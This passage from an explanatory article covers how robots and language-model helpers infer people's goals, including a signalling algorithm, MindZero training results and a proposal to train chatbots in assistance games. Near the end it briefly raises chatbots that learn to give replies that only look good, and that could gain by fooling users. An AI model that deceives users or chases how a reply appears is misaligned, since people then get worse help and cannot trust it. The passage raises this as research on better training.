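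They prove that this single round of reasoning gives the best possible joint strategy when each goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by signalling. Their algorithm checks whether a task meets these conditions. They tested it on the block example, without human participants.

The result depends on the person being reliable as well as communicative. If the person chooses among signals with β = 1, and the imagined robot is equally noisy, a block at the side raises the probability that the new robot assigns to A only from 20 to 31 per cent, so the new robot would still build B. With β = 5, the probability rises to 71 per cent.

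A person who doesn't know that they are supposed to signal is a bigger problem. Suppose that 20 per cent of people want A, and that those who want B choose either first move at random. The ordinary robot always builds B and is right 80 per cent of the time. The new robot builds the right thing for everyone who wants A but for only half of those who want B, so it is right 60 per cent of the time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that earlier researchers raised a similar concern, but respond that their robot gives people more control even when its model of them is wrong, because a different move leads to a different result. This argument is good for a robot that someone uses every day, since they can learn how it responds to their moves, but weaker for a first encounter.

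### Language models as helpers

A language model can suggest goals that nobody listed in advance. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, trained small language models to watch someone work, list several possible goals and give each a probability. The training needs no record of what the person really wanted. It rewards the model according to

Σ qᵢ log[P(actions | goal i) × P(goal i)] − Σ qᵢ log qᵢ

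where qᵢ is the probability the model gives to goal i. The first sum is higher when the likely goals explain the person's actions and are plausible in themselves. The second term rewards the model for spreading its probability over several goals, so that it doesn't settle on one too early.

Plausibility matters because the guess that a person wants every object in the house could explain almost any action. This is a milder form of the problem that any behaviour fits any goal. Zhang and colleagues judged plausibility in the household task with a pretrained language model, which supplied assumptions about what people normally want.

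They tested the models in two simulated tasks. In one, a helper works out which two coloured blocks someone wants to bring together. In the other, it fetches objects for household jobs such as setting a table. The table gives the percentage by which the helper sped up the task:

| Model that infers the goal | Blocks | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before training (Qwen3-VL-4B for blocks, Qwen3-4B for household) | 1.4 | 2.3 |
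| The same small model after MindZero training | 23.0 | 19.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0 | 9.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.0 | 17.7 |

In the block task, GPT-5.2's and Gemini-3-Flash's guesses about the goal kept changing, so the helper kept changing direction and never picked up a block in time. Zhang and colleagues ran both models without extended reasoning because the helper had to act in real time, so the experiment didn't test the models at their best.

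Representing uncertainty greatly increased the speed-up in the household task. When the researchers trained the model to give only its single best guess, the speed-up fell from 19.1 to 10.3 per cent. When they kept several guesses but removed the reward for spreading probability among them, the speed-up was only 5.2 per cent. A model that lists alternatives but assigns nearly all the probability to one of them can apparently do worse than one that makes a single guess.

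Twelve people then did four of the household tasks themselves. The trained model sped them up by 19.7 per cent, compared with 2.6 per cent for the same model without the training and 23.4 per cent for Gemini-3-Flash. The difference between the trained model and Gemini-3-Flash was not statistically significant, but with so few participants the study could easily have missed a real difference. The study also tested only whether the helper could recognize a goal the researchers had assigned, not whether it could tell a participant's goals from their bad habits.

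The helper in these experiments can't ask the person questions, so its gains come from acting sensibly while it is unsure, which is a different skill from knowing when to ask. Chatbots can ask, but Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the usual training discourages it because raters compare single replies. A chatbot therefore learns to give an answer that looks good immediately instead of asking a question that would lead to a better answer later.

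They suggest training chatbots in an assistance game instead. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the chatbot had completed it. The chatbot would benefit from asking a clarifying question whenever it led to a better result. It would also gain less by fooling the user, because the judge would know the real task. For a coding assistant, the task could be a set of tests that the finished program must pass, some of them hidden from the user.

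This could work well for programming, where a user who overlooks a bug has clearly made a mistake. For the smoker, someone would have to write the hidden task before training began. If they wrote that he wants to quit, the chatbot would learn to treat his requests for cigarettes as lapses, and if they wrote that he wants to smoke, it would learn to fulfill those requests.
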